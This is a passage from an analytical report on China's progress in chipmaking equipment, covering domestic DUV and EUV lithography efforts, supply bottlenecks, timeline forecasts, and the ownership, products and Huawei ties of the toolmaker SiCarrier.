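| Financial Times | 12 by the end of 2026 | 9% of shipments |
| The Information | about 20 in 2027 | 12% of planned capacity |

The higher figure for 2026 may reflect a newer plan or include prototypes from earlier years. Tom's Hardware reported that Yuliangsheng had delivered three test machines by late 2025, but nobody has confirmed this.

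Comparing the number of machines also makes the Chinese side look stronger than it is. ASML's best immersion scanners process 330 wafers an hour with an overlay of 2.5nm, while Yuliangsheng and Aishengna have published neither figure. A slower scanner with worse overlay processes fewer wafers, and fewer of the chips on them work.

It is unclear how many machines customers have received. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported on 30 July that Aishengna had delivered its first five. But CFi's *国产DUV光刻机量产突破 28nm设备加速替代* (2026), a Chinese financial news item, still said on 5 November that about five deliveries to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT were expected during 2026.

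The Financial Times reported in September that SMIC had bought and was testing Yuliangsheng machines, and that Huawei was testing them on its own lines. The tests used simpler chips than the AI chips the machines are ultimately meant to make, and SMIC still relied on ASML for production. By early December 2026 no chipmaker had publicly confirmed that a Chinese immersion scanner had qualified for production.

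### Lenses, lasers, tracks and resist

The projection lens is probably the hardest part to replace. An aperture of 1.35 requires a stack of large, almost flawless lens elements. Germany's Zeiss has been ASML's only supplier of projection optics since 1983, and Yuliangsheng's scanners reportedly contain Zeiss lenses too. Zeiss told the Financial Times that it sells lithography optics only to ASML, and the newspaper's sources suggested the lenses could have come from the second-hand market.

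If that's right, the supply can't grow much. Taking a lens from a working ASML scanner puts that scanner out of use, so only lenses from scrapped or spare equipment would add to the number of scanners in China.

Chinese lens makers, some with money from Huawei, are working on replacements. One sign of their level is a Shanghai supplier's first projection lens, which had just shipped when CNFOL ran the company news item *芯颐和（米莱芯程子公司）首套iline曝光光学系统顺利发运* (2026). The lens was for i-line light, the same long wavelength that SMEE's simplest scanner uses.

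Lasers are another weak point. Their light must stay within a very narrow band of wavelengths to keep the image sharp, and it must be strong enough to keep exposures short. Three foreign firms, Cymer (which ASML owns), Gigaphoton and Coherent, have more than 80 percent of the market for 193nm lasers. The leading Chinese developer, Beijing RSLaser, has a 193nm prototype for 90nm and 65nm scanners. Tom's Hardware considers it generations behind what a 28nm immersion machine needs. The East Money post claims that SMEE's immersion scanner already uses an RSLaser source. RSLaser may have a newer model that it hasn't shown, but the post is weak evidence for one.

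Tom's Hardware also reports that many critical parts still come from Japan, and that supplier delays limit output in 2026 to about five machines. Tighter Japanese controls, which the MATCH Act is meant to bring about, could make this worse.

A scanner also needs a track beside it to coat wafers with photoresist and develop them after exposure. Tokyo Electron had 89 percent of the track market in 2022. Naura's subsidiary Kingsemi has reached the 28nm generation with its tracks and is aiming for 14nm.

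Chinese firms are further behind in photoresist, with under 1 percent of the market for the immersion type. Nata Opto-electronic passed a customer's qualification in December 2020 but still had little volume in 2024. The chairman of Xuzhou B&C expects mass production of China's most important advanced resists to take five more years.

Tracks and resist are a less urgent problem than lenses and lasers. Chinese fabs already buy tracks and resist from Japan for their ASML scanners, and can use them with a Chinese scanner too. If Japan stopped selling them, they would become a bottleneck for both the Chinese and the ASML scanners.

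### The EUV prototype

EUV is much harder because air and glass absorb the light. The whole path has to be in a vacuum, with mirrors instead of lenses. ASML makes the light by firing a laser at 50,000 droplets of tin a second.

In December 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed people, that a secret state project in Shenzhen had finished an EUV prototype early that year. The machine fills nearly an entire factory floor and generates EUV light, but it had not made a working chip. Its builders used parts from older ASML machines and from second-hand markets. Reuters' sources said the prototype would have been nearly impossible to build without former ASML employees. The government wants working chips from the machine by 2028, but the sources thought 2030 was more realistic.

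Even that would be far from commercial use. ASML shipped its first sample EUV machines in 2006, but chipmakers didn't use EUV in commercial production until 2019. A large part of the problem was getting enough light. Tom's Hardware reports that a group at Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts, while ASML's production machines deliver about 600. It is unclear whether the Shenzhen prototype uses this group's design.

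### When Chinese scanners might be good enough

In response to the July reports, JP Morgan's analysts distinguished between a handful of machines and machines fit for high-volume manufacturing. In their view, the important measures are yield, overlay, throughput and reliability "over thousands of wafer runs", and the reports contained no evidence on any of these.

UBS expects Chinese immersion scanners to reach high-volume production within two to five years, partly because patents on light sources have surged, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). UBS thinks a Chinese EUV machine is unlikely within a decade.

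The AI Futures Project uses a stricter milestone for immersion, which is Chinese scanners in large-scale commercial use for 7nm chips. To estimate when China will reach it, the project starts from a comparable point in China's progress and adds the time the industry or ASML needed from there.

| Time the pioneers needed | Chinese starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years, from the first DUV research tool (1988) to TSMC's 7nm production (2018) | SMEE's founding, 2002 | 2032 |
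| 27 years, from ASML's first KrF scanner (1991) to 2018 | SMEE's first KrF scanner, 2011 | 2038 |
| 8 years, from ASML's machines of 2007 to its 7nm-capable NXT:1980Di (2015) | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 2033 |
| 11 years, from ASML's machines of 2007 to 2018 | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 2036 |

The first two rows give the study's widest range, 2032 to 2038, with a midpoint of 2035. The same approach puts commercial EUV production at 5nm between 2037 and 2044. These dates are meant as a starting point for forecasts, not as the study's final view.

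There are good reasons to expect China to be faster. Its engineers know which approaches worked for ASML, and they can hire ASML's former staff, take its machines apart and perhaps steal its secrets. They also have generous state funding and increasingly capable AI for software and simulation. The historical gaps may also be too long because nobody needed 7nm chips in the 1990s. The industry spent part of those 27 or 30 years waiting for a use for better scanners, and China already has one.

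However, ASML worked with the world's best suppliers and chipmakers. China's suppliers are weaker, and a fab with low yields has more trouble telling whether the scanner or another machine caused a fault. The 2032 date is also counted from 2002, even though SMEE's first project largely failed.

The July reports came out after the forecast but barely change it. The study already forecast that Yuliangsheng would have a scanner like the NXT:1950i in mass production in 2027. ASML first shipped that model in 2009, six years before the NXT:1980Di and nine before TSMC's 7nm production, so counting from 2027 again gives 2033 to 2036. If the machines of 2026 are already that good, the dates are only one year earlier. UBS's earlier dates do not necessarily conflict, since a scanner can be in volume production for 28nm chips years before it is good enough for 7nm.

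Much depends on how soon fabs run large numbers of wafers on the new machines, and they have little reason to do so while they can still use ASML's scanners. But officials reportedly relax the 50% domestic-equipment rule only where no Chinese tool exists, so fabs will find it harder to claim that exception once Aishengna has a scanner to sell.

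## SiCarrier and Huawei

SiCarrier is a Shenzhen company that wants to sell fabs almost every kind of machine they need. Yuliangsheng, the start-up whose immersion scanner SMIC is testing, split off from it. People familiar with SiCarrier's plans told Reuters in 2025 that it aimed to overtake Naura and AMEC. SiCarrier is harder to assess than either because it is unlisted and publishes no accounts. Most of the evidence about it comes from unnamed people, patents and its own staff at trade shows.

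### Who owns SiCarrier

SiCarrier started in 2021. Its controlling shareholder is Shenzhen Major Industry Investment Group, a city investment company, according to Liu's *新凯来将亮相2026湾芯展 半导体装备赛道再引关注* (2026). This is consistent with ownership data in National Business Daily's *实探2026湾芯展* (2026), which show that the Shenzhen agency that manages state assets indirectly owns all of the parent company, SiCarrier Technologies. Some reports date SiCarrier to 2022, which is probably when the subsidiary that sells the machines was set up.

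On paper, Huawei owns no part of SiCarrier's parent company. Stewart Randall of the consultancy Intralink wrote for TechNode that the same city group has also invested in Peng Xin Wei and Swaysure, two other companies with links to Huawei. But Huawei is based in Shenzhen, so a city fund that backs local chip companies would probably invest in some of Huawei's partners anyway.

### The evidence of a tie to Huawei

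The most detailed account comes from Pan, Zhu and colleagues at Reuters, who spoke to 10 unnamed people with knowledge of the business in 2025. Industry executives told them that SiCarrier grew out of a Huawei unit that made chip tools. One person said Huawei had also seconded several employees from its chip-design arm, HiSilicon, to SiCarrier. The secondments would be strong evidence of a working relationship, but that person is the only source for them.

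The claim about SiCarrier's origin has some indirect support. Bernstein analysts thought it "nearly impossible" for such a young company to have developed and fully tested so many complex machines. The number of machines is less surprising if Huawei engineers had been working on them for years before 2021, but that would not show the machines were ready to sell.

SiCarrier's patents reveal more about its ambitions than about Huawei. Pan and colleagues reviewed 92 patents that SiCarrier and its parent filed in China between October 2022 and March 2025, covering etching, deposition, wafer measurement and parts for DUV scanners. The best known, from 2023, describes making 5nm-class chips without EUV by using quadruple patterning, in which the fab doubles the number of lines twice by forming films on their side walls.

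The South China Morning Post linked this patent to the 7nm chip in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone, according to TrendForce's *Decoding SiCarrier* (2025). Huawei has filed its own patents on quadruple patterning, as Bloomberg's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) notes. The overlap is weak evidence of cooperation, because multiple patterning is an established technique and the obvious one for any Chinese company without EUV. A patent is also not proof that the method gives an acceptable yield.

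Some potential customers seem to believe that SiCarrier is tied to Huawei. Three of Reuters' sources said some fabs were reluctant to use SiCarrier's machines because they feared their trade secrets would reach Huawei. Their fear doesn't prove that information reaches Huawei, but fabs have good reason to check before they let a toolmaker in. The US government also cited the connection when it put SiCarrier on the Entity List.

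At least one commercial link is on the record. The chief executive of Long Sight, SiCarrier's test-instrument subsidiary, has named Huawei as a user of its oscilloscope, according to Kuai Keji's *新凯来半导体设备全面量产！万里眼90GHz示波器卖爆了* (2026). But companies often buy instruments from firms they have no other connection with.

Huawei told Reuters that it was not affiliated with SiCarrier. Ownership data support the denial if it means only that Huawei owns no shares in SiCarrier. It is harder to accept as a denial that the companies work closely together, since Reuters and the Financial Times have both reported close ties. The two companies very likely do work closely together, but there is no public evidence that Huawei controls SiCarrier.

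### The machines and what they would replace

SiCarrier first showed its products in March 2025, at the SEMICON China trade show in Shanghai. Liu counted 31 machines in six classes, while Reuters counted 30. In October 2026, SiCarrier again exhibited machines, this time for etching, diffusion (heating a wafer so that added atoms spread into the silicon), deposition, optical inspection, optical metrology, and physical and X-ray metrology. These are probably the same six classes.

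The machines have the names of famous mountains:

| SiCarrier machine | Job | Foreign machine or makers it would replace |
|---|---|---|
| Wuyi | Etching | Applied Materials' Sym3 |
| Emei | Epitaxy (growing a crystal layer on the wafer) | Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron |
| Changbai | Chemical vapour deposition | Applied Materials, Lam, Tokyo Electron |
| Putuo | Physical vapour deposition | mainly Applied Materials |
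| Ali | Atomic layer deposition | ASM International, Tokyo Electron |
| Several models | Inspection and metrology | mainly KLA |

The etcher is the only machine in this table with a specific foreign counterpart, because an employee told Randall that it was similar to the Sym3. The employee gave no figures for speed, evenness or reliability, so it is unclear how similar the two are. For the other machines, the table lists the leading makers. TrendForce, citing a Chinese report, names ASML as a leader in atomic layer deposition, but this is almost certainly a mix-up with ASM International, another Dutch company.

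The atomic layer deposition machine could matter most, because the method in SiCarrier's patent depends on such machines and Chinese firms have barely begun to sell them.

SiCarrier did not exhibit a scanner at either show, although it has said it has lithography equipment for 28nm chips. Yuliangsheng now does that work, if the Financial Times is right. TNW's *China's answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports* notes that the newspaper describes Yuliangsheng as a spin-off building its own machine, whereas reports in July described Aishengna as absorbing its team. Nobody has confirmed either version. Both could be true if Yuliangsheng still operates under its own name within a larger group, which would fit the two companies' shared address.

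### Why KLA's market is hard to enter

Two of Reuters' sources thought SiCarrier had its best chance in inspection and metrology, because no Chinese company yet dominates there. That also suggests the field is difficult. According to Kuai Keji, Bernstein estimated in May 2026 that Chinese firms had 31 percent of the domestic market for etching machines in 2025 and 27 percent for deposition, but only about 10 percent for inspection and metrology. For all wafer fabrication equipment, their share was 21 percent, up from 16 percent a year earlier.

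An optical inspection machine shines light on the wafer and compares each chip with its neighbours to find differences. This is fast, but small defects are very hard to see. A particle much smaller than the wavelength scatters light in proportion to the sixth power of its diameter, so a particle half as wide scatters only 1/64 as much. The machine has to separate that faint signal from light scattered by the circuit pattern while the wafer moves quickly underneath.

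Electron beams can find much smaller defects and reveal electrical faults, such as a broken connection under the surface, but they are slow. A 300mm wafer holds about 700 trillion squares 10 nanometres wide. A single beam reading 100 million of these squares a second would take about 80 days to scan one wafer. With 100 beams it would take about 20 hours, but the machine would have to keep all the beams focused and stop them from disturbing one another. Fabs therefore use electron beams on small samples of the wafer.

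SiCarrier is trying to build this kind of machine too. Its October 2026 brochure added two products, according to Jiemian's *2026湾芯展参展企业数量同比增长66%至上千家 新凯来公开两款新设备* (2026). One scans wafers with several electron beams and uses AI software to find and classify defects. The other checks photomasks, where a single flaw can be reproduced on every wafer. Jiemian doesn't give the number of beams, speed or smallest detectable defect for either machine.

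Inspection machines depend on experience as much as hardware. Their software has to distinguish the few defects that ruin chips from a far larger number of harmless irregularities, and it improves with data on real wafers from many fabs. KLA has had access to such wafers for decades. A new inspection machine is also harder to check than a new etcher. A fab can check an etcher by measuring its wafers on a trusted KLA machine, but to check an inspection machine, it has to find out which defects the machine missed.

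One of Reuters' sources said the main worry about SiCarrier's reported tie to Huawei was that Huawei might learn customers' process settings. Inspection and metrology machines record the results of a fab's process in great detail, so a fab that distrusts SiCarrier has more reason to avoid its inspection machines than its etchers.

### What fabs are known to use

In March 2025 SiCarrier said that SMIC and Hua Hong were customers and that some of its etchers were already in use on production lines for power chips, according to TrendForce's *China's SiCarrier's Bold Roadmap* (2025). Power chips control electric current and have much coarser features than advanced logic chips. SiCarrier also said it had set up joint laboratories with several fabs and expected to announce its first batch of commercial orders by the fourth quarter.

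Two of Reuters' sources said in May that most of the machines were still in development and not ready for production. SiCarrier's statement could still be true, since a few etchers could be in use on simple chips while most other products were unfinished. But the sources' account conflicts with Liu's later description of all 31 as ready for mass production at their launch. Reuters also heard that some fabs had bought machines to show support for a state venture, so a confirmed sale might not mean a machine was good enough for regular use.

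By September 2025 SiCarrier had orders worth more than 10 billion yuan, according to unnamed sources of the Chinese outlet Jiemian, cited in TrendForce's *China's Chip Tool Maker SiCarrier Reportedly Hits RMB65B Valuation, Secures Billion-Yuan Orders* (2025). The sources expected revenue of 4.5 billion yuan in 2025 and 7.5 billion in 2026, excluding lithography. SiCarrier's 2026 revenue would then be a little over half of AMEC's, if AMEC keeps up its pace of the first nine months of 2026. SiCarrier has not published any figures that could be used to check these numbers.

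SiCarrier did not attend SEMICON China in March 2026. Two subsidiaries, Long Sight and the circuit-board design software maker Qiyunfang, went instead, according to TrendForce's *Naura Reportedly Unveils Hybrid Bonding Tool at SEMICON China* (2026). TrendForce gives no reason for SiCarrier's absence. Possible explanations include problems with the machines, a wish to avoid attention from Washington, and a full order book.

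In October SiCarrier exhibited again, at a trade show in its home city. National Business Daily's reporter saw small models of the machines and a display much like the earlier one. An employee told the media that SiCarrier's equipment was in mass production and that many Chinese fabs were using it, including for advanced logic and memory, which would be a big advance on power chips. But the employee didn't say which fabs, which process steps or how many machines, and a fab trying out one machine could count as a user.

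Some outside evidence makes the claim more plausible. Industry people told the Securities Times that Chinese fabs were testing domestic equipment more intensively in 2026, and that tests that used to take several months could now take as little as one month. They said many Chinese machines were in use 80 or even 90 percent of the time. But they were talking about Chinese equipment in general, and no fab has publicly confirmed making advanced chips on SiCarrier's machines.

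### The attempt to raise $2.8 billion

In May 2025 Reuters reported that the Shenzhen government wanted to sell about a quarter of a SiCarrier unit for $2.8 billion, which valued the unit at 80 billion yuan (about $11 billion). The unit did not include the lithography business. Most of the money was meant for research, and one source thought the deal could close within weeks.

It is unclear how the sale ended. In September TrendForce, citing the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily, reported that SiCarrier was in its second round of outside funding, at a valuation of 65 billion yuan, again excluding lithography. Reuters had called the earlier attempt the first round, so that round may have closed by then, or it may have failed at the higher price, since the new valuation was almost a fifth lower. There appears to be no public confirmation that either round closed or of how much money SiCarrier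 received.

The 2026 ownership data show the city still owning all of the parent, but this doesn't settle the question because outside investors were supposed to buy into a unit below it. A stock market listing would clear up much of this, along with the questions about customers and revenue. Jiemian's sources expected SiCarrier to move ahead with a listing by 2027, when they thought it would make a profit of 2 billion yuan.

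Even 65 billion yuan was about 14 times SiCarrier's expected revenue for 2025. Investors paying that price would mostly have been betting on machines that fabs had not yet adopted.

### Huawei as coordinator

The Financial Times reported in September 2026, citing several unnamed people, that Huawei was coordinating China's work on DUV lithography by investing in parts suppliers, helping toolmakers get their machines into fabs such as SMIC's, and testing Yuliangsheng's scanner on its own production lines. Huawei could play this role without any formal connection to SiCarrier.

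Much of the money comes through Hubble, Huawei's investment arm, which TNW calls by its Chinese name, Habo. Hubble has invested in chip companies since 2019, including many makers of lasers and optical parts for data centres (Li, 2026, *Huawei Hubble builds China's InP optical chip stack*). In lithography, it has backed Beijing RSLaser, which makes light sources, and Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, whose very precise optics could one day replace the Zeiss lenses.

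Zhiqi is still very small compared with Zeiss. TNW reports that a Huawei-backed fund bought 37 percent of it in 2023 for about $15 million, which values the firm at roughly $40 million. But it has a promising parent, Castech, which makes optical crystals and sells to both ASML and Huawei.

Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at Bernstein, told the Financial Times that Huawei was acting as a project manager. In Lin's view, a prototype achieves nothing by itself because thousands of suppliers and customers have to act together, which requires "a central orchestrating power". Without one, each company has a reason to wait for the others. A lens maker won't expand until somebody orders scanners, the scanner maker can't improve its machine without running wafers, and a fab doesn't want to lose wafers to an unfinished machine.

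Huawei is well placed to break this deadlock. SMIC makes its chips, so Huawei can offer business to a fab that agrees to test a Chinese scanner, and it can tolerate some bad wafers on its own lines. It also badly needs a Chinese scanner that works, since it cannot buy advanced chips from TSMC. Lin thinks further American restrictions could push more fabs to work with Chinese scanner makers, which would then improve much faster than expected. ASML's finance chief makes a similar argument but, unlike Lin, has sales to protect.

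A coordinator can bring customers and money sooner, but it can do little to shorten the years of work needed to make a good lens or a stable laser. Huawei's involvement may also deter the customers SiCarrier needs outside Huawei's circle. One Reuters source thought SiCarrier would have to separate completely from Huawei to become a large company, and would still need several years to test and improve its machines.
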